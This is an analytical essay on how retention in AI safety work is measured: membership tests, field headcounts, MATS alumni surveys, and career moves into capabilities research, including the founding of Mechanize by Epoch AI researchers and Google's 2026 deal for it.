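# What counts as leaving AI safety work

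## What does a retention figure for AI safety count?

AI safety work is work meant to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence. Some of it is technical, such as researching why a model behaves as it does or testing whether it can do something dangerous. The rest includes drafting legislation, advising governments and running training programs. Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main result is a more powerful AI system. Frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) employ people to do both. Researchers move between the two kinds of work, between employers, and sometimes out of AI altogether. A retention figure is an estimate of how many stay in AI safety, and it depends heavily on what the person who computed it counted as leaving.

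Thomas Larsen's career is a good test case because most of its steps are on record. He entered the field through MATS, a large fellowship program that pairs AI safety researchers in training with mentors. Fellowships in this field are funded training or research placements, usually lasting a few months. According to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, its fellows now spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Thomas Larsen* lists him in the summer 2022 and winter 2023 cohorts. He continued this work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for a federal authority to license frontier AI development. He now works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop.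 Its team page gives his title as Research Lead and mentions both earlier jobs.

Larsen worked in grantmaking alongside his other jobs. Larsen (2023), in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, announced the new group on 28 August 2023. Two days later, he joined Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023) in answering questions for a fund that made grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. MATS describes him as a guest fund manager there, a temporary post that the fund was trying out by 2021, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). Manifund, a site where donors can give an individual a budget to pass on, shows that Larsen has given $100,000 to four projects since 2025, when he was already at the AI Futures Project.

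The number of times he has left AI safety depends on what is counted. He has left two employers, MIRI and the Center for AI Policy, so a count of departures gives two. Someone who counts only technical research would record one exit, in 2023, and no return. Someone who counts research of any kind, including forecasting, would record the same exit and a later return. Someone who goes by the purpose of the work would record no exit, because the Center for AI Policy (2023) described its business as "policy to mitigate catastrophic AI risks".

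Whether he counts as having left can depend on one word in the Center's descriptions of him. The launch post calls him "a former technical AI safety researcher". Center for AI Policy's *Thomas Larsen*, a short biography, omits "technical" and calls him "a former AI safety researcher". Someone coding careers from the biography alone could reasonably record him as having left. Profiles also go out of date. MATS still lists him as "currently" a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which no longer operates (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*).

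### Retention, conversion, headcount and turnover

The retention rate is the share of people in AI safety work at a starting date who are still in it at a later date. For a later date *t*:

retention rate = (members of the starting group who are in AI safety work at *t*) ÷ (everyone in the starting group)

The calculation includes only people who were in the field at the start, so newcomers cannot raise the rate. It also leaves out anything that happened between the start and end dates. If lobbying is outside the field and forecasting is inside it, Larsen would count as gone in a survey taken in late 2023 but as retained in one taken today.

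A conversion rate has a different denominator from a retention rate. It counts everyone who took part in a program, whether or not they did AI safety work before. One example is MATS's report that 80% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The other 20% did not necessarily leave the field, because some of them may never have had a job in it. Some of the 80% may have been working in it before they applied.

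A headcount is the number of people in the field at one date. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives headcounts of a few dozen people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Turnover is the share of a single employer's staff who leave that employer in a given period, wherever they go next.

An invented example shows how much these figures can differ. Suppose 100 people work in AI safety on 1 January. During the year, 15 of them move from one safety organization to another, 10 quit the field, and 40 newcomers arrive and stay. Employers have lost 25 of their 100 staff, so average turnover is 25%. Field retention is 90%, because the 15 who changed employer stayed in the field. The headcount has grown by 30%, to 130. Now suppose that a fellowship took 50 participants that year, including 20 of the original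 100, and that 40 of the 50 do safety work afterwards, 15 from the original group and 25 newcomers. The program can report a conversion rate of 80%, while retention among the participants who were already in the field is 75%. All of these numbers are correct, but a reader who saw the 25% and the 90% in separate articles might think the writers disagreed about the facts.

An exit is a change of status that a given definition records as leaving, and by itself it shows little about what became of the person's work. An exit is a loss if that work no longer serves AI safety, as when a researcher becomes a piano teacher. A redeployment is a move to another kind of role that still serves AI safety, and Larsen's move from research to legislation fits this description. A count restricted to technical research would record both Larsen and the piano teacher simply as exits. A transfer to capabilities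 is a move, or a change of duties, after which the person's work mainly advances capabilities. If a manager at a frontier lab moves an employee from safety evaluations to training a stronger model, the employee has made this transfer without changing employers, and neither the company's turnover nor a list of former employers will show it.

Two retention percentages are comparable only if both have a stated starting group, time window and membership test, which is the rule for deciding who is in the field (by employer, role, content of the work, motive or effect). Fellows who have just finished a 12-week program would presumably leave at a different rate from staff with five years' experience. The MATS figure has no stated time window. The program has trained people since late 2021, so the percentage may well combine alumni who finished a few months ago with alumni who finished more than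 four years ago. The membership test is also easy to leave out. Clay, who reviewed the profiles of more than 600 fellowship alumni, has said of his own retention figure that he "didn't have a formal definition and was eyeballing it a bit".

### The 2025 field count

The most detailed public headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the field has about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), or 1,100 in total. Its author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of work split among part-time workers.

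The author listed organizations and gave each a founding year and a size. The technical list has 70 organizations, of which 67 were active in 2025 with a total of 604 FTEs. The non-technical list has 49 organizations and 500 FTEs. To estimate each size, the author checked the organization's team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what the author calls "an intuitive guess". The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest technical entry at 50 FTEs, followed by Anthropic at 40. For the labs, the author meant to include only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and acknowledges that this leaves out staff who work on safety part of the time. One reader objected that Google DeepMind's safety team, listed at 30, had passed 40.

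The total includes only people at organizations that present themselves as doing AI safety. It leaves out university researchers who work only on AI safety but whose groups don't carry that label, and language-model researchers who divide the week between alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks. The total also overcounts in places. It includes 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which covers a broad range of AI ethics and humanities topics. One of the centre's own staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of that work bears on governing very advanced AI. The undercount is probably the bigger problem. Another reader noticed that the new edition had raised the figures for all past years, and inferred that the present total might be too low by 50 to 100%. The author replied that the new edition covers more organizations and uses a different model of how they grew.

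That model makes the count useless for retention. The 2022 edition assumed that each organization began with one FTE and grew in a straight line to its current size. The 2025 edition gives each organization its current size in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it began. Applying this rule to the published technical table gives a total of 108 FTEs for 2016, which is hard to reconcile with the few dozen people that 80,000 Hours reports for 2017, and the author has conceded that the early figures are too high. Worse for measuring exits, holding each organization's size constant rules out any net loss of staff and hides everyone who left, whether or not they were replaced.

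The tables can record a departure only when a whole organization closes. The technical table lists MIRI as closed in 2024, with 10 FTEs, while the non-technical table lists it as founded in 2024, with 5. Read literally, this means that ten researchers left and five advocates joined. Some of them may be the same people with new duties, but the tables don't show whether they are. The Center for AI Policy has since wound down, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*. It appears in neither table, and the non-technical one has no column for closures. The count therefore omits Larsen's time there, though he is presumably one of the five FTEs at the AI Futures Project, which the author classifies as advocacy.

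Better data on staff sizes would not remove the difficulty, because a change in headcount shows only arrivals minus exits. FTEs rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, a net gain of 700. If each FTE is one person and nobody both joined and left in between, that gain could mean 700 arrivals and no exits, which is 100% retention, or 1,000 arrivals and 300 exits from the original 400, which is 25% retention. The 21% annual growth rate that the author fitted to the technical FTEs is compatible with either. The net gain is also uncertain, because some of the organizations that the author added in 2025 already existed in 2022.

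### Whether anyone has published a census

Nobody appears to have published a full census of the field. The closest in name is a hiring form that 80,000 Hours released as a census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and moved to its online User Portal in 2026. Respondents agree to let 80,000 Hours share their details with more than 100 possible employers and co-founders, and they need to give only a name, an email address and a LinkedIn page or CV. The form is open to anyone interested, whether or not they have ever held a safety job.

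This has obvious weaknesses as a basis for retention figures, because participation is voluntary, interest in the field is enough to qualify, and someone who has lost interest has little reason to come back and say so. 80,000 Hours does screen the employers who receive the data. It shares responses with teams whose work it thinks helps with existential risk from AI, which includes some safety teams at big companies and excludes capabilities-focused roles. It does not seem to have published totals from the responses or a breakdown by employment status.

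80,000 Hours also commissioned newer estimates of how many people work on these risks from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record at prediction. Those too were unpublished when Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, mentioned them in reply to a reader. From knowing the organizations, he estimated that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The low end of his range for this one part of the field is about the same as the 1,100 FTEs that the 2025 count gives for the whole field. Even an agreed total would not give a retention rate, because calculating one requires looking up the same named people at two dates. The closest public attempt is the work on fellowship alumni, which covers only people who went through those programs.

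## By what test is someone still working on AI safety?

Anyone who looks up the same people at two dates must also decide whether each person is in the field at each date. The test can be the person's employer, their role there, what they work on, why they took the job, or what effect their work has.

Four invented examples show how much these rules differ. An interpretability researcher joined a frontier lab's safety team because she worries about models that deceive their users. An accountant works for a nonprofit that works only on AI safety. He answered an ordinary job advertisement and has no opinion about AI. An engineer at the researcher's lab works on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of text. She took the job to gain influence over how the lab handles dangerous models. An academic proves theorems about robustness, which is how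 well a model performs when someone tampers with its input. He enjoys the mathematics and is not interested in AI risk.

| Test | The person is in if... | Interpretability researcher | Accountant | Pretraining engineer | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | the organization's main purpose is to reduce severe risks from AI | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Role | the person's team or post has AI safety as its assigned purpose | In | Out | Out | Out |
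| Content | most of the person's working time goes to tasks that directly address a risk on a stated list | In | Out | Out | In, if the list covers robustness |
| Motive | the person took the job mainly to reduce risks from AI | In | Out | In | Out |
| Effect | risk is lower than it would be if the person did not do this job | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The lab's main purpose is to build models, so the employer test leaves out the researcher as well as the engineer.

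Of the four, the employer test counts only the accountant as in the field, and the role test counts only the researcher. Two surveys using these tests could therefore report the same headcount without counting any of the same people. The content and motive tests give the same results for the researcher and the accountant, but opposite results for the engineer and the academic.

### Employer and role

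The employer test needs only public information, and it counts the support staff a nonprofit needs to operate. Scholars use a version of it to collect papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew part of its collection of AI safety research from a list of organizations that includes specialists such as the Center for AI Safety, but also DeepMind, Google Research and Meta. Applying that list to people would count thousands of employees who build products. The test also cannot distinguish the researcher from the engineer, because they share an employer and so are either both counted or both excluded.

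The role test separates them by their jobs within the company. The 2025 field count takes this approach to the labs, where its author meant to include only full-time safety teams, but it counts everyone at most other organizations. The test works well wherever employers draw clear lines between teams. It fails when a team's label doesn't match the work. If a colleague does exactly what the researcher does, but on a product team called "model understanding", the test excludes him. It also excludes the academic, whatever he proves, because he has no safety team to join, and the accountant, because his job is bookkeeping, even though everyone around him works on safety.

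### Content

A content test applies wherever the work happens, and an outsider can often check it by reading what a person has published. But someone must first specify which risks count and how directly a task must address them. Published definitions differ on both points, and the academic's case shows how much.

Someone who works on robustness is ordinarily still working on AI safety under the definition used by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends. ETO developed the definition with analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers research focused on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions, whatever the researcher's reasons. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also lists robustness under AI safety but excludes protection against traditional cybersecurity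 threats.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses a narrower definition, centered on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse and loss of control. It classes adversarial robustness as safety when it concerns language models or AI agents, and as ordinary reliability research when it concerns narrow vision models. Under this definition, the academic would no longer be working on AI safety if he replaced the language model in his theorem with an image classifier.

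Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) adds a condition about purpose. Improving the general competence of AI systems or preventing smaller disasters, such as collisions between autonomous vehicles, does not automatically count, but it can if the researcher does it as part of "a coherent plan" for minimizing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. The pretraining engineer could therefore qualify if she has such a plan, but the academic, who has none, probably would not qualify by proving theorems about everyday failures.

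People who disagree about which risks count as AI safety also disagree about what the field should be. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, including bias and invasions of privacy as well as catastrophes. They argue that work on all these harms is continuous, and that each project should compete for attention on its merits. They think the boundary matters in practice because it affects whom policymakers treat as experts. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly need different names.

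There is a practical reason to measure retention separately for AI safety and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and confirmed 2,182 as AI safety and 4,226 as AI ethics. If authors divide in similar proportions, a combined retention rate would mostly describe people in AI ethics, and it could stay high even if many people who work on catastrophic risk left. Separate rates would serve both sides of the dispute without judging which harms matter more.

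The content test excludes the accountant because none of his tasks addresses a risk from AI, yet the nonprofit's researchers depend on somebody doing that work. One remedy is to restrict the count to researchers and say so. Another is to include support staff at organizations where most of the other work qualifies. Published figures often leave unclear whether support staff are included. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security", but that phrase doesn't make clear whether "directly" excludes an alumnus who manages a safety group's finances.

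### Motive

Motive is easy to survey because one question is enough, the respondent already knows the answer, and nobody has to compile a list of organizations or risks. It also captures a difference that the content test misses. The engineer might well move to the safety team if she came to believe she could do more good there, while the academic would have no such reason to stay with robustness if a more elegant problem came along.

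Nobody else can check the answer, and the respondent may have talked herself into it. Almost anyone at a frontier lab could give the engineer's reason, influence, and if she likes the work and the salary, she has an incentive to find it convincing. She could also say that somebody worse would take her place. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* considers an "alignment-minded person" who does capabilities work on the assumption that an equally capable but less concerned researcher would replace them. That assumption may be true in a particular case, but it can justify staying in the job every year, whatever the lab does, and a survey would record the same good motive each time.

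Nobody appears to have measured how often people rationalize capabilities work in this way. The argument is a reason to treat survey answers with caution, but it does not show that any particular respondent is deceiving herself.

A survey should ask why someone does the job now. Their reason for taking it stays the same even if they later stop caring about safety, so asking about that reason can't detect the change. The survey could also borrow the Future of Life Institute's idea of a plan and ask the engineer which decisions she expects to influence, by when, and what would make her resign. A later survey could then check her answers.

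Asking people whether they "work on AI safety" is a less reliable test. In *Alignment and Safety, part one*, a researcher says, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The essay remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. A survey that relied on the label could therefore record someone as having left when only the popular label had changed.

A project's aim is also different from an employee's motive. Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply their test to research projects. The accountant wants a salary, but he contributes to his nonprofit's projects, which aim to reduce harm. Someone who extended their test to the people who support a project could count him as working on AI safety, while the motive test excludes him.

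### Effect

People ultimately care about the effect of the work. A donor who pays for a fellowship values a full safety team only as a means of reducing risk. A test based on effect is also simple to state, since it compares the risk with the person in the job to the risk without them. But it is hard to apply because only one of those two situations ever happens.

For the engineer, the comparison depends on who would otherwise have had the job, whether she gains any influence, how well she uses it, and how much her daily work speeds up the development of stronger models. For the accountant, it depends on how much good the nonprofit does and how much worse it would run with the next-best candidate. The researcher's findings might make models safer but might also help make them more capable, which some people think is true of all safety work. The academic's theorem could go unread for ten years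 and then become the basis of a check that every lab runs.

That last possibility means a survey can't use effect to decide who still works on AI safety, because the verdict on someone's work in 2026 could change in 2036 without the person having done anything in the meantime. Employer, role, content and motive are all substitutes for effect, and there are no data on which of them predicts it best. Content is the strongest candidate for the default test, because an outsider can check it and it applies in any workplace. Employer and role are easier to determine, but they only approximate content. Motive is useful as an additional question, particularly for people like the engineer.

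### The consistency requirement

Any test must apply equally to people entering and leaving the field. If taking a certain kind of job counts as joining AI safety, then moving into that kind of job from elsewhere in the field must not count as leaving.

Suppose a field consists of 100 safety researchers. Over a year, 20 of them move into operations jobs at safety nonprofits, where they manage offices and hiring. The nonprofits also hire 30 outsiders for identical jobs, and nothing else changes.

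- If operations work is outside the field, there are 20 exits and no entries. Retention is 80% and the headcount falls to 80.
- If operations work is inside the field, there are no exits and 30 entries. Retention is 100% and the headcount rises to 130.
- If the outsiders count as entries and the researchers as exits, retention is 80% and the headcount rises to 110.

Either of the first two results is defensible. The third is not, because 50 people now do the same job and the count includes only the 30 outsiders. Counting the 20 researchers but not the 30 outsiders is the opposite mistake, and it gives 100% retention and a headcount of 100.

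This mistake is easy to make when different people count arrivals and departures. A training program has an incentive to count its alumni's jobs generously, while a critic worried about a loss of research talent may count departures strictly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they are applying from the one that actually determines their verdicts. Someone counting may therefore sincerely state one definition of AI safety but use two. Comparing the verdicts on people who entered a job with those on people who moved into it would expose the difference.

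Let V be a rule that takes a person's situation on a given date and returns "in" or "out". An entry is a change from out to in, and an exit is the reverse. The same V must apply to everyone on every date. Under the motive test, people with the same job can still get different verdicts, because their reasons are part of their situation, but the surveyor must ask them the same question.

A researcher with ten years' experience who moves to operations may well take more out of research than an outsider adds by arriving. A count of members doesn't measure the size of that loss. Defining the researcher as "out" and the outsider as "in" would only obscure it.

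The requirement also covers changes in the definition over time. Albergotti described the term "AI safety" as expanding to include everything from human extinction to algorithmic bias. If one survey uses a narrow meaning and the next uses a broad one, the headcount can grow without anybody being hired. Switching from broad to narrow would count some people as leaving when they had not changed jobs. Silva and Oduro avoided this problem by applying one set of definitions to all six years of papers. They found confirmed safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, an increase that a change of definition cannot explain.

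### Is the boundary too vague to use?

A skeptic could accept all this and still say the boundary is too vague for any of the tests to work. Experts in measuring the field partly agree. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* calls "AI safety" "a fuzzy catch-all", and ETO says measurements of AI safety research are inherently imprecise because it has no objective definition.

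But a vague boundary distorts a figure only if many people stand near it. Take a starting group of 100 people. If 78 are clearly still in, 18 are clearly out and 4 are borderline, retention lies between 78% and 82%, and the vagueness hardly matters. If 50 are clearly in, 20 are clearly out and 30 are borderline, the range is 50% to 80%, which is too wide for most purposes. The definition could be equally vague in both cases. What differs is the number of borderline people, and somebody has to go and count them. (Borderline cases in the starting group would widen the range further.)

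The best available evidence concerns papers. Silva and Oduro used a language model to screen titles and abstracts, and it marked 3,172 papers as possible safety research. A second stage assessed how central safety was to each paper and removed 990 (31%) because safety was only a minor part of them. That is a lot of borderline work, but the share is inflated because they designed the first screen to keep doubtful papers.

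They also had a second language model repeat the classification on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but only 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough to keep it. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for the first decision and 0.46 for the second. The lower figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because kappa falls when most items belong in one category, and a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.79. Still, it seems easier to agree on a paper's subject than on how much safety matters to it. The same difficulty would arise in classifying people who divide their week between safety and something else.

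Evidence about people is much weaker. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an older profile of the problem, estimated what proportion of each organization's listed employees worked directly on existential risk from AI. It gave a 90% confidence interval of around 100 to around 1,500 people and acknowledged "a lot of subjective judgement". Some of that fifteenfold range came from other problems, including missing staff, people counted twice and people who no longer worked in the area, so it supports the skeptic less than it appears to.

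Nobody seems to have published a count of the people near the boundary. Anyone who codes career profiles could produce one by adding a "borderline" category to "in" and "out", then reporting the retention rate with and without the borderline people.

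## Is a move to capabilities research always a loss?

In 2024, MATS asked the alumni of its first four programs what work they were doing. Three of them chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". One described the job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and another as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The remaining alumnus wrote "AI safety-boosting startups at Entrepreneur First's def/acc incubator". (The abbreviation stands for defensive acceleration, the idea that technologists should speed up inventions that protect people from dangerous ones.)

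The label fits some of these jobs better than others. Pretraining gives a model most of its general ability, so the alumnus on the pretraining team has probably moved to capabilities, though a four-word description can't settle it. Someone on such a team might spend the day filtering weapons recipes out of the training data. "Alignment and pretraining" could be a job with two parts, and we would need to know the size of each to apply a content test. The alumnus at the incubator describes safety work and may have ticked the capabilities box only because start-ups sell AI products. Another alumnus, who told MATS about co-founding a for-profit AI safety company, is not among the three, so two people with rather similar jobs seem to have ticked different boxes.

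The three cases can fairly be read as one transfer, one borderline case and one redeployment. Three people are too few to show how common such moves are, and the survey's published figure of 1.4% in capabilities work is based on only one of them, because the other two replied too late to be included.

Whether a real transfer is a loss depends partly on what it is compared with. Let *s* be the value of the safety work that someone gives up by moving, *b* the new job's benefit to safety, and *c* the harm it does by speeding up AI. Moving is better than staying only if *b* is greater than *s* + *c*. It is better than leaving AI altogether, say to teach piano, if *b* is greater than *c*, because *s* is lost either way. Someone can therefore show that a capabilities job is better than quitting without showing that it is better than staying.

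### What a capabilities job could do for safety

The usual defense of such a move is that an employee who worries about AI risk may be able to push a lab toward caution when it decides what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. For that to justify a particular move, she must have some say in decisions that affect risk, and she must use it differently from whoever would otherwise have had the job. Her colleagues must sometimes change course because of her, and she must still be worried by the time she is senior enough to influence decisions. A new hire on a pretraining team has little say and gains more by making models better, so the harm starts in her first week and the benefit may come years later.

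The influence argument is stronger for a group than for one person. Suppose that a fifth of a lab's capabilities researchers worry about catastrophic risk and all resign on principle. Progress would probably slow by much less than a fifth, since the lab would hire replacements and computing power would keep growing. But the remaining researchers would be the ones who weren't worried enough to leave. If an experiment produced an alarming result two years later, there might be nobody left at the lab who wanted to stop.

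This is a good argument against a mass resignation but a weaker one for recruiting one more safety researcher into capabilities, because the lab in the example already has plenty of worried people. It is also a thought experiment. The three MATS alumni gave descriptions only a few words long, and none mentioned a decision they had changed. Better evidence would be a list of specific decisions, with accounts from people on both sides of each one.

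A capabilities job also teaches useful skills. One alumnus told MATS that they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. This is some evidence that industry teaches engineering better than a fellowship does, but it doesn't show that the job has to be in capabilities. Another alumnus was about to join an Anthropic team working on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. This alumnus expected to gain engineering experience at a frontier lab, career capital and savings from a safety job.

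Skills learned in capabilities work help safety mainly if people bring them back, so assessing this argument requires knowing how many people return. The MATS survey can't provide that rate, because it covered current work and did not follow people through later jobs. A study would have to take, say, 100 people who moved from safety to capabilities and check how many were back in safety three years later. A promise to come back would deserve very little weight if only 3 had returned, but if 50 had, time in capabilities would look like a form of training that loses half the people who take it.

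For someone joining Anthropic, a more natural defense may be that the company is a safer developer than its rivals and that the world is better off if it stays at the frontier. This argument holds only if the company really is more careful, if being ahead lets it set standards that others follow, and if the others don't simply speed up to catch it. Worry about catastrophic risk played a part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and people who want to reduce that risk still disagree about whether the result was more safety research or a faster race. It was plausibly both, in which case whether the net effect was good depends on how much each one mattered.

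The last argument is that a capabilities salary can fund safety research through donations. Fellows in the summer 2023 MATS program received $4,800 a month, so an engineer who gave away $57,600 a year could cover one fellow's stipend for twelve months, though not the office, the housing or the mentor's time. The donation may buy less extra research than that suggests, since 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The bigger weakness is that someone can also earn a large salary in finance or ordinary software, where *c* is close to zero. Money is a reason to take a capabilities job only if the job pays enough more than those alternatives to make up for the harm.

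### Why it could be worse than quitting

A safety researcher who leaves to teach piano doesn't make AI more powerful, but one who moves to capabilities research may. How much she adds depends on who the lab would have hired instead. If the lab had an equally good candidate, she adds little there, although that candidate may do capabilities work somewhere else. She adds more if the lab was short of people with her skills.

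One person's effect on the pace of AI is probably too small to measure, but it can still be more than zero. The same is true of one person's effect on almost any hard research problem, including alignment. Researchers who excuse capabilities work by saying that their effect is too small to matter therefore can't consistently claim that their own safety research was important. Comparing the two kinds of work requires estimating the expected size of each effect.

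Safety researchers who move to capabilities research also take knowledge with them. Someone who has spent three years learning to measure whether a model can do a task knows a lot about how to train a model to do it. A researcher who leaves to teach piano has the same knowledge but no longer uses it. The move to capabilities is a greater loss when the person's specialty is close to what labs need, as evaluation and interpretability often are. A researcher who worked mainly on legal liability would bring much less that a pretraining team could use.

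The job may also change what the person believes. Her salary and any shares in the company now depend on the models getting better, and her friends at work mostly think that building them is a good idea. If her worries fade, she will not have the influence she hoped to have. It is hard to tell from outside whether money or evidence changed her mind. Someone who works with powerful models every day could reasonably conclude that they are easier to control than she had feared. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to record people's beliefs before and after they move, and compare the changes with those of similar people who stayed. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to suspect that money played a part, but the suspicion does not justify dismissing what any particular person says.

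When 80,000 Hours shares candidates' details, it distinguishes between safety teams and capabilities roles. This is sensible if skills and salary are the main attractions, because a safety job at a lab offers both with a smaller *c*. The strongest argument against this distinction also applies to many safety jobs, because staff on any team gain money and standing when the lab's models become more powerful, and people outside are freer to tell the public what is going on. This argument is more convincing for someone whose main contribution would be explaining the risks than for someone whose experiments need access to an unreleased model.

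A retention study should count an open move to capabilities research as an exit under any test based on the content of the work. Calling the move a loss is a further judgment, which the study would do better to record in a separate column, along with the reason.

### The founding of Mechanize

The best-documented recent case involves Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies and forecasts trends in AI. In April 2025, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced a start-up called Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two would stay for another month or so. On its website, Mechanize described its purpose as enabling "the full automation of the economy" and put total wages worldwide at around $60 trillion a year.

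Mechanize builds simulated work environments, benchmarks and grading systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, a model attempts a task, such as repairing a large program, in one of these environments. Software grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Better tasks and graders tend to produce more capable models, so building them is capabilities work by any ordinary definition.

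The founders argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that full automation is inevitable and desirable, so the only real choice is whether to speed it up or wait for others to do so. They don't defend the company as a way to gain influence over a lab or to fund safety research. To show that automation is inevitable, they cite inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The founders also cite failed attempts to control technology, such as American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. They think automation is desirable because it could bring vast material wealth and medical cures that greatly extend people's lives.

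The founders' argument from inevitability doesn't fully support their conclusion. They accept that barriers can delay a technology, and many of their critics want delay because it would leave more time to learn how to control powerful systems. Simultaneous invention is also evidence only that a device was coming anyway. Two engineers independently built jet engines in the late 1930s, but one could infer very little from that about how safe air travel would be thirty years later. If the founders were completely right about inevitability, however, one argument for joining a lab would be weaker, since an employee who hoped to influence which systems the lab builds could at most affect when they arrive.

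The following month, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to the charge that their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they respond mainly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone. They object that the book offers almost no evidence from existing systems. They also argue that developers make AI safer the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong, and that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If that is right, capabilities companies do a good deal of safety work as part of their normal business, and *c* is much smaller than the critics think. One reader answered that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence now is weak evidence.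 This is the main disagreement, and facts about the founders' careers can't settle it.

Some critics treated the move as a betrayal. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI, wrote to Besiroglu, "You are a traitor". Dyos also quotes an X user who took the announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding into capabilities work at the labs. That accusation is unproven, but the announcement does show that people who had learned to measure and forecast AI progress at a nonprofit thought they could build a business on improving AI. If outsiders now expect others to do the same, they may be less willing to fund such nonprofits or share information with them, a harm that someone leaving to teach piano would not cause.

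Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave a more useful criticism in *You Better Mechanize*. He thinks much depends on when superintelligence arrives, which the founders did not expect before 2045. If they are right, he writes, automating ordinary jobs could be a good way to get practical benefits from AI, and speeding that up might make sense. If it comes much sooner, the same work leaves less time to prepare and makes a good outcome less likely. He also describes training data for automating jobs as "dual use", because teaching models to do more kinds of work may make them more intelligent in general.

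Mechanize is weak evidence that incentives change beliefs. Mowshowitz listened to a long podcast interview with Besiroglu and Erdil from around the time of the launch, and concluded that starting the company followed easily from their beliefs. The founders' essays can't establish whether the beliefs or the company came first, since they published them six and seven months after the announcement. But Barnett had been open about his doubts for some time before the announcement, so at least in his case the beliefs seem to have led to the company.

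Anyone who joins a safer developer to keep it ahead has to allow for rivals buying the means to catch up. Google's deal with Mechanize is one example, though it doesn't establish a pattern. By August 2026, Google was negotiating to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) attributes Google's interest to competition in programming tools, where OpenAI and Anthropic had won customers with Codex and Claude Code. Google completed the deal for Mechanize's talent in September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report.

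According to his LinkedIn profile, Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind since August. He may now be in a position to influence a frontier lab, and perhaps has the means to make large donations. Neither would help safety as his critics understand it unless he came to share more of their concerns, so someone classifying his career should not assume a benefit from the job title.

### Was Epoch's forecasting safety work?

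The founders can have left AI safety only if they worked in it. Mowshowitz calls Epoch an "AI Safety organization", Dyos calls it an AI governance institution, and Infobae describes it as a firm focused on evaluating AI models. Epoch's own founders announced it as an organization that would support AI strategy and improve forecasts about transformative AI, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. That description doesn't include reducing risk, although "AI strategy" was a common name for thinking about how to handle advanced AI well.

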